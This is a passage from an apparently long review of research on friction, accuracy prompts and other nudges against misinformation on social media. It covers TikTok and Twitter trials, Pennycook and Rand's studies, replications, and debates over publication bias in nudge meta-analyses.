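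Ershov and Morales did not assign users at random, and news around an election might interest one side more than the other, so they looked for the same pattern outside politics. Sharing of college football teams' tweets fell less in mainly Republican counties than in Democratic ones, which supports their view that conservative users were more likely to ignore the prompt. They also relied on other organisations' ratings of whole outlets, not individual stories, so they could have missed a fall in the sharing of false stories from usually accurate outlets. Their results are still strong evidence against Twitter's hope that a general obstacle would slow misinformation in particular.

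### TikTok's notice on unverified videos

TikTok applied friction only to doubtful videos. According to Gizmodo, TikTok's moderators send these videos to fact-checking partners, including PolitiFact. TikTok removes a video if the partner finds it clearly false and labels it if the result is inconclusive. Creators cannot appeal against the label.

From February 2021, according to Northeastern University, viewers of a labelled video saw a grey box with the words "Caution: video flagged for unverified content". Anyone who tapped the share button then saw a second box asking whether they were sure. The cancel button was red and the button for sharing anyway was transparent, so the prompt used salience as well as friction.

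Hernandez (2021) announced the prompts for TikTok in *New prompts to help people consider before they share* and reported that, in a test, viewers shared the flagged videos at a 24 percent lower rate and likes fell by 7 percent. Irrational Labs, the consultancy that designed the prompts with TikTok, reports in *How behavioral science reduced the spread of misinformation on TikTok* that the 24 percent is a comparison with a control group, which makes it better evidence than Twitter's figures for the retweet button. But neither company published the original sharing rate or the number of viewers, and the consultancy shared only what it legally could.

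Liking a video required no extra tap, so the fall in likes suggests that the notice itself put people off. The pause may account for only part of the 24 percent fall in sharing. The number of flagged videos that were false is also unknown. TikTok used the label for claims that fact-checkers could not settle, often during unfolding events, and some of those claims may have turned out to be true.

### A randomised trial of prompts before offensive replies

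The most rigorous test of friction on a live platform was a six-week trial on Twitter that dealt with insults. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) ran it from 26 February 2021 with 219,052 users and reported it in *Reconsidering Tweets*. All three worked for Twitter, which paid for the research, but they published their design and full results.

When a user tapped the button to send a reply in English, an algorithm estimated how likely it was to contain threats, harassment or personal attacks. If the score was high enough, users in the treatment group saw their draft again and could send, edit or delete it. This happened at most twice a day. Users in the control group wrote similar replies but never saw this screen. The researchers had checked the algorithm beforehand on 1,929 replies, 95 percent of which were judged toxic by a majority of human raters.

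Users in the control group sent an average of 6.20 offensive replies during the trial, and those in the treatment group sent 5.80. This 6.4 percent difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. In total, users sent an average of about 199 replies in the control group and 201 in the treatment group. Given the margin of error, the prompt is unlikely to have reduced total replies by much more than 1 percent.

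People sent 69 percent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 percent and revised 22 percent. In a sample of 100 revised replies, 37 were less offensive than the draft, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were more offensive. Some users had only put asterisks in a swear word.

These details roughly account for the observed difference of 0.4 replies per user between the treatment and control groups. Users in the treatment group drafted 1.94 replies each that qualified for a prompt. Cancelling removed 9 percent of those, and revising made about another 7 percent inoffensive, which comes to 0.3 replies per user. They also drafted about 0.1 fewer such replies each than users in the control group.

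The second of these effects suggests that the prompt changed later behaviour too. By the end, 12.9 percent fewer people in the treatment group than in the control group had written a fifth offensive reply. But people cancelled 11 percent of replies the first time they saw the prompt and a smaller share each time after that. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing its wording and design from time to time.

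They also found that replies to the prompted tweets were slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9 percent compared with 3.1 percent). This comparison is weaker because users in the treatment group had already cancelled some of their drafts, perhaps the ones most likely to provoke an angry reply.

*Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (Grüning and Kamin, 2025) cites a field experiment by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, in which a similar prompt raised the number of civil comments by 12.5 percent. Instagram, YouTube and other platforms have also adopted such prompts.

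It is unclear how far this result applies to misinformation. An algorithm can usually recognise an insult from its wording and the post it answers, but a false claim about boiling water looks like any other household advice. People may also regret an angry insult within seconds, while someone who believes a false story has no reason to regret sharing it. Every prompted user saw the same screen, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effect of learning that Twitter might disapprove.

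### Making people explain themselves

*Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false* (Fazio, 2020) tested a more demanding pause in a survey experiment. Fazio showed 24 political headlines, half of them false, to 501 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. One group rated how likely they were to share each headline, from 1 to 6. The other group did the same, but first had to explain how they knew the headline was true or false.

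| Average willingness to share (1 to 6) | No explanation | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False headlines | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False headlines seen for the first time | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False headlines already seen once in the study | 2.07 | 1.85 |

Participants who did not do the task were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. The task made people less willing to share false headlines without reducing their willingness to share true ones. The proportion who would probably have shared at least one false headline fell from 57 to 39 percent. The task had about half as much effect on false headlines that people had already seen, perhaps because familiar claims seem truer. This gives platforms a reason to intervene early.

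In Vanderbilt University's *Researchers say this simple trick could stop the spread of misinformation* (2020), Fazio suggested that pausing can help people resist sharing a false story they were at first willing to share. Her experiment tested more than a pause, because participants knew that some headlines were false and had to search their memory for reasons. Fazio acknowledged that giving reasons might have slowed people down, reminded them of what they knew or made accuracy seem more expected, and that her study could not determine which of these mattered.

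Writing a justification is also a lot to ask of someone about to share a headline, and probably too much for a nudge. Twelve people abandoned the study in the explanation group and five in the other. On a platform, people who gave up at that point would not share the headline, whether it was true or false. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) therefore looked for steps that take no more effort than clicking a "like" button.

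Guriev, Henry and colleagues (2023) later compared light and heavy versions directly in *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth*. During the 2022 midterm campaign, they showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets, then asked participants whether they would like to share one of the four from their own account. Without any intervention, 28 percent shared a false tweet and 30 percent a true one.

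One group had to click once more to confirm, which lowered the sharing of false tweets by 3.6 percentage points. Another had to judge the accuracy and political slant of the tweets before deciding, which lowered it by 14.1 points, about four times as much. Neither measure changed the sharing of true tweets. But participants could share only one tweet, so some who decided against a false one may have shared a true one instead, which would hide any drop in the sharing of true tweets.

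Guriev and colleagues also built a mathematical model of why people share and fitted it to their results. In the model, almost none of the reduction came from people changing their minds about whether a tweet was true. The measures worked mainly by adding effort and by making people care more about their reputation for sharing accurate news. This is an inference from a model, but it counts against the idea that a pause helps mainly because people spot the error.

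### What happens to true posts

Because true posts far outnumber false ones, making every post harder to share mostly stops true ones. If sharing of true and false posts falls by the same percentage, false posts still make up the same proportion of what people share. Losing some jokes might be acceptable if it stops a few dangerous health claims, but losing flood warnings would not be.

Because one share leads to others, a small change in the sharing rate can have a large effect on how far a post spreads. If each share leads to 0.9 more on average, a post ends up with 10 shares in all, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A measure that makes everyone 24 percent less likely to share lowers 0.9 to 0.684, and the total falls by more than two-thirds, to about 3.2. The measure reduces the spread of true posts in the same way when it applies to them.

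TikTok limits the damage to true posts by adding the extra step only to posts that fact-checkers have doubts about. But people have to identify those posts, and the extra step does nothing about the ones they miss. Adding friction for everyone requires no judgment about truth, so WhatsApp could use it on messages it cannot read.

Corrections can also reduce the sharing of true posts. In the 2022 experiment, a link to a fact-check of the two false tweets reduced the sharing of false tweets by 13.6 points and of true tweets by 7.8 points. The extra click reduced the sharing of false tweets much less, but had no measurable effect on the sharing of true ones.

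There is still little public evidence on these measures. The Prosocial Design Network (2025), which collects research on platform design, noted that outsiders cannot see companies' internal tests. Apart from the work of Ershov and Morales, it had not yet seen a study of friction as a way to reduce the sharing of questionable news.

### Which measures are nudges, and which lasted

| Measure | How a user could go ahead anyway | Nudge under the 2008 definition? | Latest known status |
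|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's forwarding limits | Forward again, or copy the text | Doubtful | Kept, and tightened after 2018 |
| Twitter's prompt to read an article | Tap past it | Yes | Unclear whether X, as Twitter is now called, still shows it |
| Twitter's quote-tweet box | Leave the box empty | Yes, for those who knew they could | Withdrawn in December 2020 |
| TikTok's notice and share prompt | Tap "share anyway" | Yes | Still in TikTok's guidelines in 2024 |
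| Twitter's prompt before offensive replies | Tap to send | Yes | Unclear whether X still shows it |

The quote-tweet box shows that what users understand matters as well as what the software permits. Engadget's *Retweets are back to normal as Twitter ends its quote tweet experiment* reported that many people did not realise they could still post an ordinary retweet. The box looked to them like a demand to write something, and some may have decided not to retweet for that reason. A line of text above the box saying that a comment was optional would have made the prompt easier to avoid, and probably less effective at reducing sharing.

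TikTok's share prompt left viewers free to pass on a video, but the company also imposed a restriction that they could not bypass. Its *Integrity and Authenticity* guidelines, in the version online in May 2024, kept unverified claims about emergencies out of the main recommendation feed, so far fewer viewers would have come across them.

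## 2019 to 2024: Prompts that remind people about accuracy

Twitter's and WhatsApp's extra steps slowed true posts too, and TikTok's notice depended on fact-checkers. Accuracy prompts are meant to avoid both problems by leaving people to judge each post for themselves. In the usual experiment, a participant says whether one headline is accurate and then decides which of several unrelated headlines to share. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, the MIT professor David Rand and their colleagues began running such experiments in 2017.

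### The inattention account

Pennycook and Rand's explanation for why people share false news is called the inattention account. They argue that people can often tell true news from false and would rather not share what they know to be false, but sometimes share false news anyway because their attention is on other things. They attribute much of this to the social media setting. Users scroll quickly past news, family photos and cat videos, and accuracy doesn't matter for most of what they see. Each post also shows a count of likes and shares, which draws attention to what friends will think of it.

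The first evidence was a gap between what people believe and what they would share. *On social media, most people do care about accurate news* (Dizikes, 2021) describes a survey experiment in which 1,015 Americans saw 36 political news stories, half of them false. Some participants, chosen at random, judged whether the stories were accurate, and the others said whether they would share them. When false stories suited their own politics, the sharing group said they would consider sharing 37.4 percent of them, but the accuracy group judged only 18.2 percent accurate. According to Nieman Lab's *Why do Americans share so much fake news?* (2021), nearly 60 percent of participants said it was extremely important to share only accurate content, and about 25 percent said it was very important, though people can easily say this in a survey without acting on it.

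The gap between what people judge accurate and what they say they would share may come from how the questions are worded. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* points out that the two groups in such studies answer differently worded questions, and reports that the wording changes how well people separate true from false when they answer about sharing. In one version, the first group says whether "the claim in the above headline" is accurate, and the second says whether they would consider sharing "this story". Someone who doubts the claim might still want to share the story to laugh at it. This weakens the gap as evidence for inattention, but it does not affect experiments in which everyone answers the same sharing question and only some people see a prompt first.

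### Sharing as a sum of motives

Pennycook, Rand and their colleagues turned the account into a simple mathematical model. The value a person sees in sharing a post is:

value = −a₁ × β_F × F + a₂ × β₂ × C₂ + a₃ × β₃ × C₃ + …

F is how false the post is, and the Cs are its other features, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each β is how much the person cares about one of these features, and each a is 1 if the person is attending to that feature at that moment and 0 if not. The higher the total, the more likely the person is to share the post. Standard economic models set every a to 1, which means people always weigh everything they care about. In this model, people can attend to only a few features at a time, and the situation largely determines which ones.

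Suppose a football fan sees a made-up story about a rival team's captain, which he would doubt if he stopped to think. He has three motives, with their strengths in parentheses: he dislikes sharing false stories (6), enjoys a joke (3) and wants to please his friends (2). He can attend to only two of them at once.

| Motives he attends to | Sum | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| All three, if he could | −6 + 3 + 2 | −1 |
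| The joke and his friends | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy and the joke | −6 + 3 | −3 |
| Accuracy and his friends | −6 + 2 | −4 |

If a user shares whenever the value of sharing is above zero, he shares the story only when he is not thinking about accuracy, even though accuracy matters most to him. If he thinks about accuracy for 20 of 100 such stories, he shares the other 80. A prompt that makes him think about accuracy for 28 of them lowers his shares to 72, a fall of 10 percent.

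The prompt changes what the fan attends to without changing what he cares about. Pennycook and Rand report some support for this. When asked how important it was to share only accurate news, people who had seen a prompt gave much the same answers as people who had not. If this account is right, accuracy prompts suit libertarian paternalism better than most measures against misinformation, because they move the fan towards the choice he would make if he could weigh all his motives.

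The model also implies that a prompt should mainly reduce the sharing of false stories, because a true story has an F of zero and thinking about accuracy gives the fan no new reason to share it. F is also in effect zero for anyone who believes a false claim, like the woman with the post about boiling water. A prompt would help her only if it led her to look the claim up.

### The COVID-19 study

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) tested the account on health news in March 2020. Much of what circulated about the virus, such as the claim that vitamin C cures it, had little to do with party politics. If only partisanship distracted people from accuracy, the distraction should have largely disappeared for these claims.

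In the first study, 853 Americans saw 15 true and 15 false headlines laid out as Facebook posts. Some judged whether each headline was accurate, and others said whether they would share it. Accuracy judgments differed between true and false headlines by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary), while sharing intentions differed by only 0.12.

The second study tested a prompt on 856 people. Half of them first judged the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to the virus, which the researchers said was for a pretest. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how likely they would be to share each of the 30 headlines. Sharing discernment was 2.8 times as high among those who had seen the prompt.

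The 2.8-fold increase is large mainly because discernment was close to zero without the prompt. The difference in ratings between true and false headlines rose from 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a true headline would be higher than one of a false headline about 51 times in 100 without the prompt and 54 times with it.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that the more accurate a headline had seemed to people in the first study, the more the prompt raised willingness to share it in the second (correlation 0.76). They made this comparison after seeing the main result, but later studies found the same pattern. It fits the idea that a prompt makes people use their own judgment, good or bad, of each headline.

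### Survey experiments and private messages on Twitter

Pennycook, Rand and four colleagues published their main experiments in *Nature* in March 2021. In one, according to Dizikes, 1,507 people said which political stories they would share, and half first rated the accuracy of one non-political headline.

| Stories people said they would share | No prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True | 33 percent | 34 percent |
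| False | 28 percent | 22 percent |
| Sharing discernment | 5 points | 12 points |

The prompt cut the sharing of false stories by about a fifth and barely changed the sharing of true ones, as the model predicts. Two more experiments with other headlines, one of them on a more representative sample, gave similar results.

In a further experiment with 710 people, some participants judged the accuracy of every story just before deciding whether to share it. This lowered the share rate for false stories from about 30 to 15 percent. From this drop, the researchers estimated that inattention accounted for 51 percent of the sharing of false stories. Another 33 percent involved stories that participants had mistakenly judged true, and the remaining 16 percent involved stories that they had judged false and would share anyway.

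I think the 51 percent is best read as an upper estimate for this setting. Someone who has just marked a story as inaccurate may decline to share it to avoid looking foolish, rather than because they were reminded about accuracy. Guriev and colleagues modelled their own Twitter experiment and attributed most of the effect of such measures to added effort and concern for reputation. For the 16 percent, the experiment shows only that people would share stories they had judged false. Nieman Lab attributes this to partisanship, but some people may have found the stories funny.

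The researchers then tried the prompt on people who did not know they were in an experiment. Using automated accounts with harmless names such as CookingBot, they followed Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart and Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as untrustworthy. Users who followed back could receive private messages, and 5,379 of them got one asking whether a non-political headline was accurate. The researchers randomised the date of each user's message, so on any given day they could compare people who had just received it with similar people who had not yet received it.

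Over the next 24 hours, users shared news from sites that fact-checkers rated as more trustworthy. Hardly anyone answered the message, but the researchers counted everyone they had sent it to, whether or not they read it, so the estimate is cautious. If one user in three read a message and it improved those readers' sharing by 3 points, the measured improvement would be 1 point.

The size of the change is harder to determine from the press reports. Nieman Lab reported that users were 2.8 times more likely to link to a mainstream outlet than to a fake or hyperpartisan site after the message, but the message's effect can't be calculated without the ratio beforehand. The researchers also scored whole news sites, so they could not tell whether users shared fewer false stories. The participants were people willing to follow back an unknown account, so they may have been unusually open to a message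 from it.

Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the later Twitter experiment by Mosleh and colleagues, in which people who had been corrected for posting false news went on to share worse content. Rand worked on both studies. The results may be opposite because a corrective reply points out a person's mistake, while a private question about an unrelated headline does not.

### The replication

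Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the second COVID-19 study in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, as part of a large project that checks social science findings. They used the original survey and analysis code but recruited people through a different company and replaced a few outdated headlines with new ones supplied by the original researchers.

The replication's first round had 701 participants, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. The researchers detected none. The project's rules then called for a second round, which added 882 people. In the pooled sample of 1,583, the prompt improved discernment.

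| Average willingness to share (1 to 6), pooled sample | No prompt | After the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.23 | 3.15 |
| False headlines | 3.04 | 2.89 |
| Difference | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Roozenbeek and colleagues estimated that the effect in their replication was about half the size of the original. It was nearer two-fifths when measured by the regression coefficient for discernment, which was 0.015 in the replication and 0.039 in the original. If prompts did nothing, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 17 times in 1,000. But the researchers tested the data twice, which makes a false positive more likely, and did not adjust for it. Doubling the figure to 34 in 1,000, a rough adjustment, still leaves it below the usual threshold of 50 in 1,000. A separate test suggested that the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not, which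 is weak evidence.

They also pointed out that the original study's results differed from its prediction. Pennycook and colleagues had registered in advance that they expected the prompt to make people less willing to share false headlines. Instead, discernment improved because people became more willing to share true ones, and the article did not mention the difference. In the replication, people did become less willing to share false headlines, with no clear change for true ones. The three survey experiments in *Nature* also matched the original prediction. The 2020 pattern therefore looks like the exception, perhaps because of chance.

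Roozenbeek and colleagues suggested that the effect may have been smaller because people had become better at spotting false claims about the virus by the time of the replication, leaving less for a prompt to improve. Discernment without the prompt was indeed higher than in the original study. They also found no significant effect among participants who passed all three attention checks, and wondered whether prompts mainly help people who are not paying attention to the survey. But the difference between attentive and inattentive participants was not significant, and the original study's team later found larger effects among attentive people in its pooled data.

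### Twenty experiments together

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, answered with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. It covered all 20 accuracy-prompt experiments their group completed between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Including the 11 unpublished experiments matters because researchers tend to publish their successes, so a review of published work alone can make an intervention look better than it is. Pennycook and Rand analysed every experiment in the same way, following the plan they had registered for the earliest ones, so they could not pick the most flattering method for each.

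On a scale from 0 to 1, prompts lowered the average intention to share false headlines by 0.034 from a baseline of 0.341, a fall of 10 percent. They did not significantly change intentions to share true headlines. Discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines, rose by 72 percent. The same results produce this larger percentage because the gap was small to begin with, so a modest change in either intention can change it by a large percentage.

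A fall of 10 percent could still matter on a platform because the effect compounds as posts spread. In the earlier example of a post with 10 shares, a tenth fewer at each step would leave about 5. This would happen only if the prompt worked equally well on everyone who saw the post and changed real sharing as much as it changes survey answers.

In the meta-analysis, asking people how important it was to them to share only accurate news worked, and so did giving them a few tips on spotting false stories. Unlike a pretest, these prompts do not disguise their purpose, which is useful for a platform that wants to be open about its aims. Telling people that most others value accuracy did little by itself. Pennycook and Rand suspect this is because it turns attention back to other people's opinions. Judging one headline raised discernment by 60 percent, and combining this with more headlines or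 other prompts raised it by 101 percent. In some versions the researchers also told people whether they had judged the practice headlines correctly, which adds a correction to the nudge.

All 20 experiments came from one group, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether other groups would get the same results. Pennycook and Rand argued that independent replications add less for online surveys than for laboratory work, since another team would run the same questionnaire. Roozenbeek and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because using a different panel at a later date halved the effect.

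### Do prompts work for Republicans?

In the replication, the prompt significantly improved discernment among Democrats but not among Republicans. This does not show that it worked better for Democrats, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are similar in size. When Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the difference between the parties directly, it was not significant. Pennycook and Rand had found weaker effects among Republicans in their Mechanical Turk samples, but not consistently in their more representative ones.

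Researchers on both sides of the dispute then agreed to settle it together. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024) combines 21 studies with 27,828 people. The teams registered their plan in advance and ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying choices on which reasonable researchers might differ, such as how to measure ideology and which participants to exclude. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions.

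The teams found a significantly stronger effect for Democrats in half of their tests for a difference between the parties. The difference appeared when the prompt asked people to rate a single headline, which one of the teams had named as a critical test, but it was not consistent across other prompts and ways of measuring people's politics. So prompts help people in both parties, though the simplest version probably helps Democrats more. The sceptics were right to suspect a difference, but the data did not support the stronger claim that prompts do not work for Republicans.

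### Sharing as a habit

In 2023 Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood published a rival account in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*. They argued that people who share a great deal do so automatically. Like the inattention account, theirs describes users who are not thinking about accuracy, but the two differ over the remedy, because a reminder may come too late to interrupt a habit.

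In the second of four studies by Ceylan and colleagues, 839 people recruited through Mechanical Turk saw eight true and eight false headlines. Half judged the accuracy of all 16 before saying which they would share, and half answered the sharing questions first. Everyone also rated statements such as "Sharing news on Facebook is something I do without thinking". The 15 percent with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 39 percent of the false headlines shared. The researchers concluded that considering accuracy does not deter habitual sharing.

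Clearer Thinking, an organisation that checks psychology studies, tried to reproduce the numbers from the original data. Its evaluators, Handley-Miner and Metskas, published their criticisms in 2025 in *Report #12* and objected mainly to the study's reasoning. People who judged accuracy first became more discerning on average, and the study found no evidence that the improvement depended on how strong their habits were. This is compatible with the prompt helping everyone equally. If it raised discernment from 20 to 25 points among people with weak habits and from 4 to 9 among people with strong ones, the gap between them would still be 16 points. A test for a difference in the effect would show none, even though the prompt had more than doubled the discernment of the habitual sharers.

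The evaluators found other faults. One of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news. The researchers did not screen out careless participants, and their main analysis was not the one they had registered, although the article said it was. They also compared strong sharers with "weak" sharers whose score was below the lowest possible, so the figures for the weak sharers were estimates from a statistical model and described nobody in the study.

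Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious these problems are. They replied that both strong and weak habitual users had changed their sharing slightly, which they said explained the lack of a difference. But if the heaviest sharers cut back even slightly, considering accuracy did deter them a little. Clearer Thinking did not run a replication because its evaluators thought the claims were too unclear to test, though they accepted that the findings might be true.

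How well prompts work on the heaviest sharers remains uncertain. A small number of accounts post a very large part of the misinformation on social media, and Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such people take part in their surveys. The Twitter results are more reassuring because the messages went to people who had a record of sharing from untrustworthy sites, but they do not show how prompts affect the few who share the most.

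### Other countries and other interventions

Nearly all the early research took place in the United States. Antonio Arechar, Pennycook, Rand and colleagues then ran an experiment on COVID-19 headlines with 34,286 people in 16 countries on six continents. Accuracy prompts and short tips on spotting false news both generally improved the quality of what people were willing to share. Like most of the American studies, this was a survey experiment.

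Prompts are hard to compare with other measures when each study uses its own headlines and participants. Lisa Fazio and a large group of colleagues therefore ran a megastudy, a single experiment that tests many interventions side by side. They assigned 33,233 Americans to a control group or one of nine interventions, including accuracy prompts, literacy tips and debunking, and showed them true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the interventions improved discernment, both when people judged accuracy and when they decided what to share. The results give platforms little reason to choose between nudges and corrections, since measures that work in different ways can all help.

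Some researchers hope to make such comparisons cheaper by trying interventions on "digital twins", AI models that imitate particular people based on their earlier survey answers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared twins with the real people in 19 studies, whose outcomes included the intention to share misinformation. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with the humans' answers, at about 0.20 on average. The twins also tended to be more rational than people, which would make them poor test subjects for prompts designed to overcome inattention.

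### How fast the effect fades

Attention shifts quickly, so a reminder may not work for long. Roozenbeek and colleagues noted that in some other areas of psychology the effect of bringing an idea to mind disappears within seconds. They tested whether the prompt had less effect on headlines later in the survey. The overall decline was just short of statistical significance, though there were some signs that the prompt worked best on the first several headlines.

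Pennycook and Rand could examine this with more people because they had recorded the order of headlines in eight of their experiments, which had 10,236 participants in total. The prompt raised discernment by 0.065 on the scale from 0 to 1 over the first four headlines and by 0.045 over the rest. The effect fell by nearly a third and then held steady until the end of the session, which never exceeded 30 headlines. Such a survey takes minutes, and people spend far longer on social media.

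The Twitter experiment provides only slightly more evidence about how long the effect lasts. The researchers measured sharing for 24 hours after they sent the message and had too few users to test for longer effects. They also could not see when anyone read it, so a user who shared better links in the evening might have read the message a minute or ten hours earlier. Pennycook and Rand see little reason to expect the effect of a single prompt to last.

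Corrections have longer-lasting effects than accuracy prompts but apply to fewer posts. In Coppock and colleagues' experiments, part of a fact-check's effect lasted more than two weeks, but each fact-check dealt with a single story. An accuracy prompt can affect how a person responds to any post they see soon afterward, including one that no fact-checker has heard of.

A platform would therefore have to repeat its prompts, and users might learn to ignore them, as some seem to have done with Twitter's prompt before offensive replies. Pennycook and Rand recommend rotating different prompts, and they hope that frequent reminders will eventually teach people to pause without being prompted. Testing this requires prompting people repeatedly over days or weeks, which researchers later tried by buying advertisements that reached millions of users.

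## 2021 to 2025: Nudges tested at scale

Most experiments on accuracy prompts asked people what they would share and finished within minutes. Researchers have tried two ways to measure how much nudges change behaviour outside surveys. Some pooled hundreds of earlier trials on food, savings, energy and health, but disagreed about how many unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished. Others bought or borrowed advertising space to run trials on social media users, including one trial with 33 million users.

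### How publication bias inflates an average

Publication bias arises when a study's result affects its chance of being published. Journals prefer statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, and researchers often don't write up the others.

Suppose a reminder letter really raises the share of people who pay a bill on time by 2 percentage points, and 100 teams each test it on a small group. Chance typically shifts each team's estimate up or down by about 4 points. A team then needs an estimate of nearly 8 points for a significant result, and only about 7 of the 100 teams will get one. If journals print only those 7, the published average will be about 9.6 points, almost five times the real effect, even though every team did honest work. If the trials were large enough to reduce the typical chance error to half a point, about 98 teams would get a significant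 result and the published average would be almost exactly 2 points.

Publication bias distorts results most where studies are small. In a biased literature, small studies report larger effects than big ones, and some statistical corrections use this pattern to estimate the average that a complete literature would show. Others estimate how much more likely significant results are to be published, and adjust the average to account for it. Both rely on assumptions about unpublished studies, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* cautions that a wrong assumption about the extent of the bias will produce a wrong estimate.

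### The average nudge, before and after correction

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications. On average, nudges changed behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations. If the results follow a bell curve, a random person from the nudged group would score higher than a random person from the control group about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

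An earlier version of the article gave 0.45. The statistician Andrew Gelman called that figure implausibly large on his blog, Statistical Modeling (2022), and passed on a reader's observation that the analysis included 11 articles by the food researcher Brian Wansink. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct.

Mertens and colleagues reported moderate publication bias. They calculated that severe bias would lower the average effect to 0.08, but kept the uncorrected figure as their main result. In July 2022 the same journal published two letters objecting to this. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) ran many correction models at once and gave most weight to those that predicted the data best.

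| Type of nudge | Uncorrected average | Corrected average | Plausible range after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Information, such as making facts visible | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.00 to 0.07 |

For all types of nudge together, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not, so the letter does not show that nudges don't work, as its title might suggest. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average rose to 0.11, and the data were about three times as likely if nudges had some average effect as if they had none. The evidence against an average effect was much stronger for information and assistance nudges. The data were about 34 times as likely if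 the average effect was zero for information nudges, and about 9 times as likely for assistance nudges. The assistance result weakens the case for accuracy prompts, which are reminders and so a form of assistance.

In the other letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) applied three corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on how widely the effects varied. If bias were severe, 95 percent of the effects would lie within about 1 standard deviation of the average, so some nudges would work very well and others would do considerable harm. With a few exceptions such as defaults, they saw no reason to expect large and consistent effects from a new nudge.

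Publication bias also interacts with p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) show mathematically that small adjustments can, surprisingly, reduce the bias when journals print little except significant results. In the reminder letter example, suppose ten of the teams that found 5 to 7 points each dropped a few awkward cases until they could report 8. Their papers would join the 7 lucky ones, and the published average would fall from 9.6 points to about 8.7. That is closer to the truth, though the literature would contain ten more misleading papers. Applying their model to Mertens and colleagues' data, Cai and colleagues estimated that p-hacking may have offset as much as 54 percent of the bias from selective publication.

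### What an average near zero leaves out

Some researchers think the corrections went too far. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post about the two letters, mainly objects to the models' assumption that the true effects of different nudges form a symmetrical bell curve. Because 91 percent of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies a large number of harmful nudges that nobody published. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any did harm, so statistics alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

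Replication Index then averages only the positive part of the curve, which gives 0.26 in the model that Maier and colleagues used and 0.44 in the other letter's closest equivalent. The corrected results therefore still leave room for nudges that work, but these averages are a poor guide for choosing one. The positive half of any spread around zero has a positive average, even if nudges do harm as often as good, and a platform cannot know beforehand whether its own prompt will fall in that half.

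The statistics paper *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (2025) gives firmer evidence that some of the effects are real. It uses the same 447 results as an example. Its test considers only results that were already significant and applies a much stricter threshold to allow for selection. The aim is that no more than about one in ten of the results that pass should be false. 202 results pass, so perhaps 180 of them reflect a real effect.

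One of the largest effects in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria that served bigger portions on some days and found that customers ate more. According to Replication Index, the figure is inflated because everyone who finished the dish received the same maximum score, which reduced the variation that the calculation divides by. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Even if the effect is real, it is doubtful that serving people more food is a nudge. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that averaging such different studies is meaningless with or without a correction for bias.

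Larger collections of studies have not removed the disagreement. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 synthesis by Hu and colleagues of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million participants. The average effect was 0.27 before correction and either 0.29 or almost exactly zero after it, depending on the method. *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?* (Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues, 2024) pooled 67 studies of on-screen nudges meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour, and found pronounced publication bias and no significant average effect.

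### The complete records of two nudge units

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, addressed the problem of missing studies by collecting every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run, including those that never appeared in a journal. Nudge units are teams that test nudges in public services, for example by sending half of a mailing list a simpler letter. DellaVigna and Linos compared the units' 126 randomised trials, which covered 23 million people, with trials from academic journals that had been included in two earlier meta-analyses. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* gives both sets of results.

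| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
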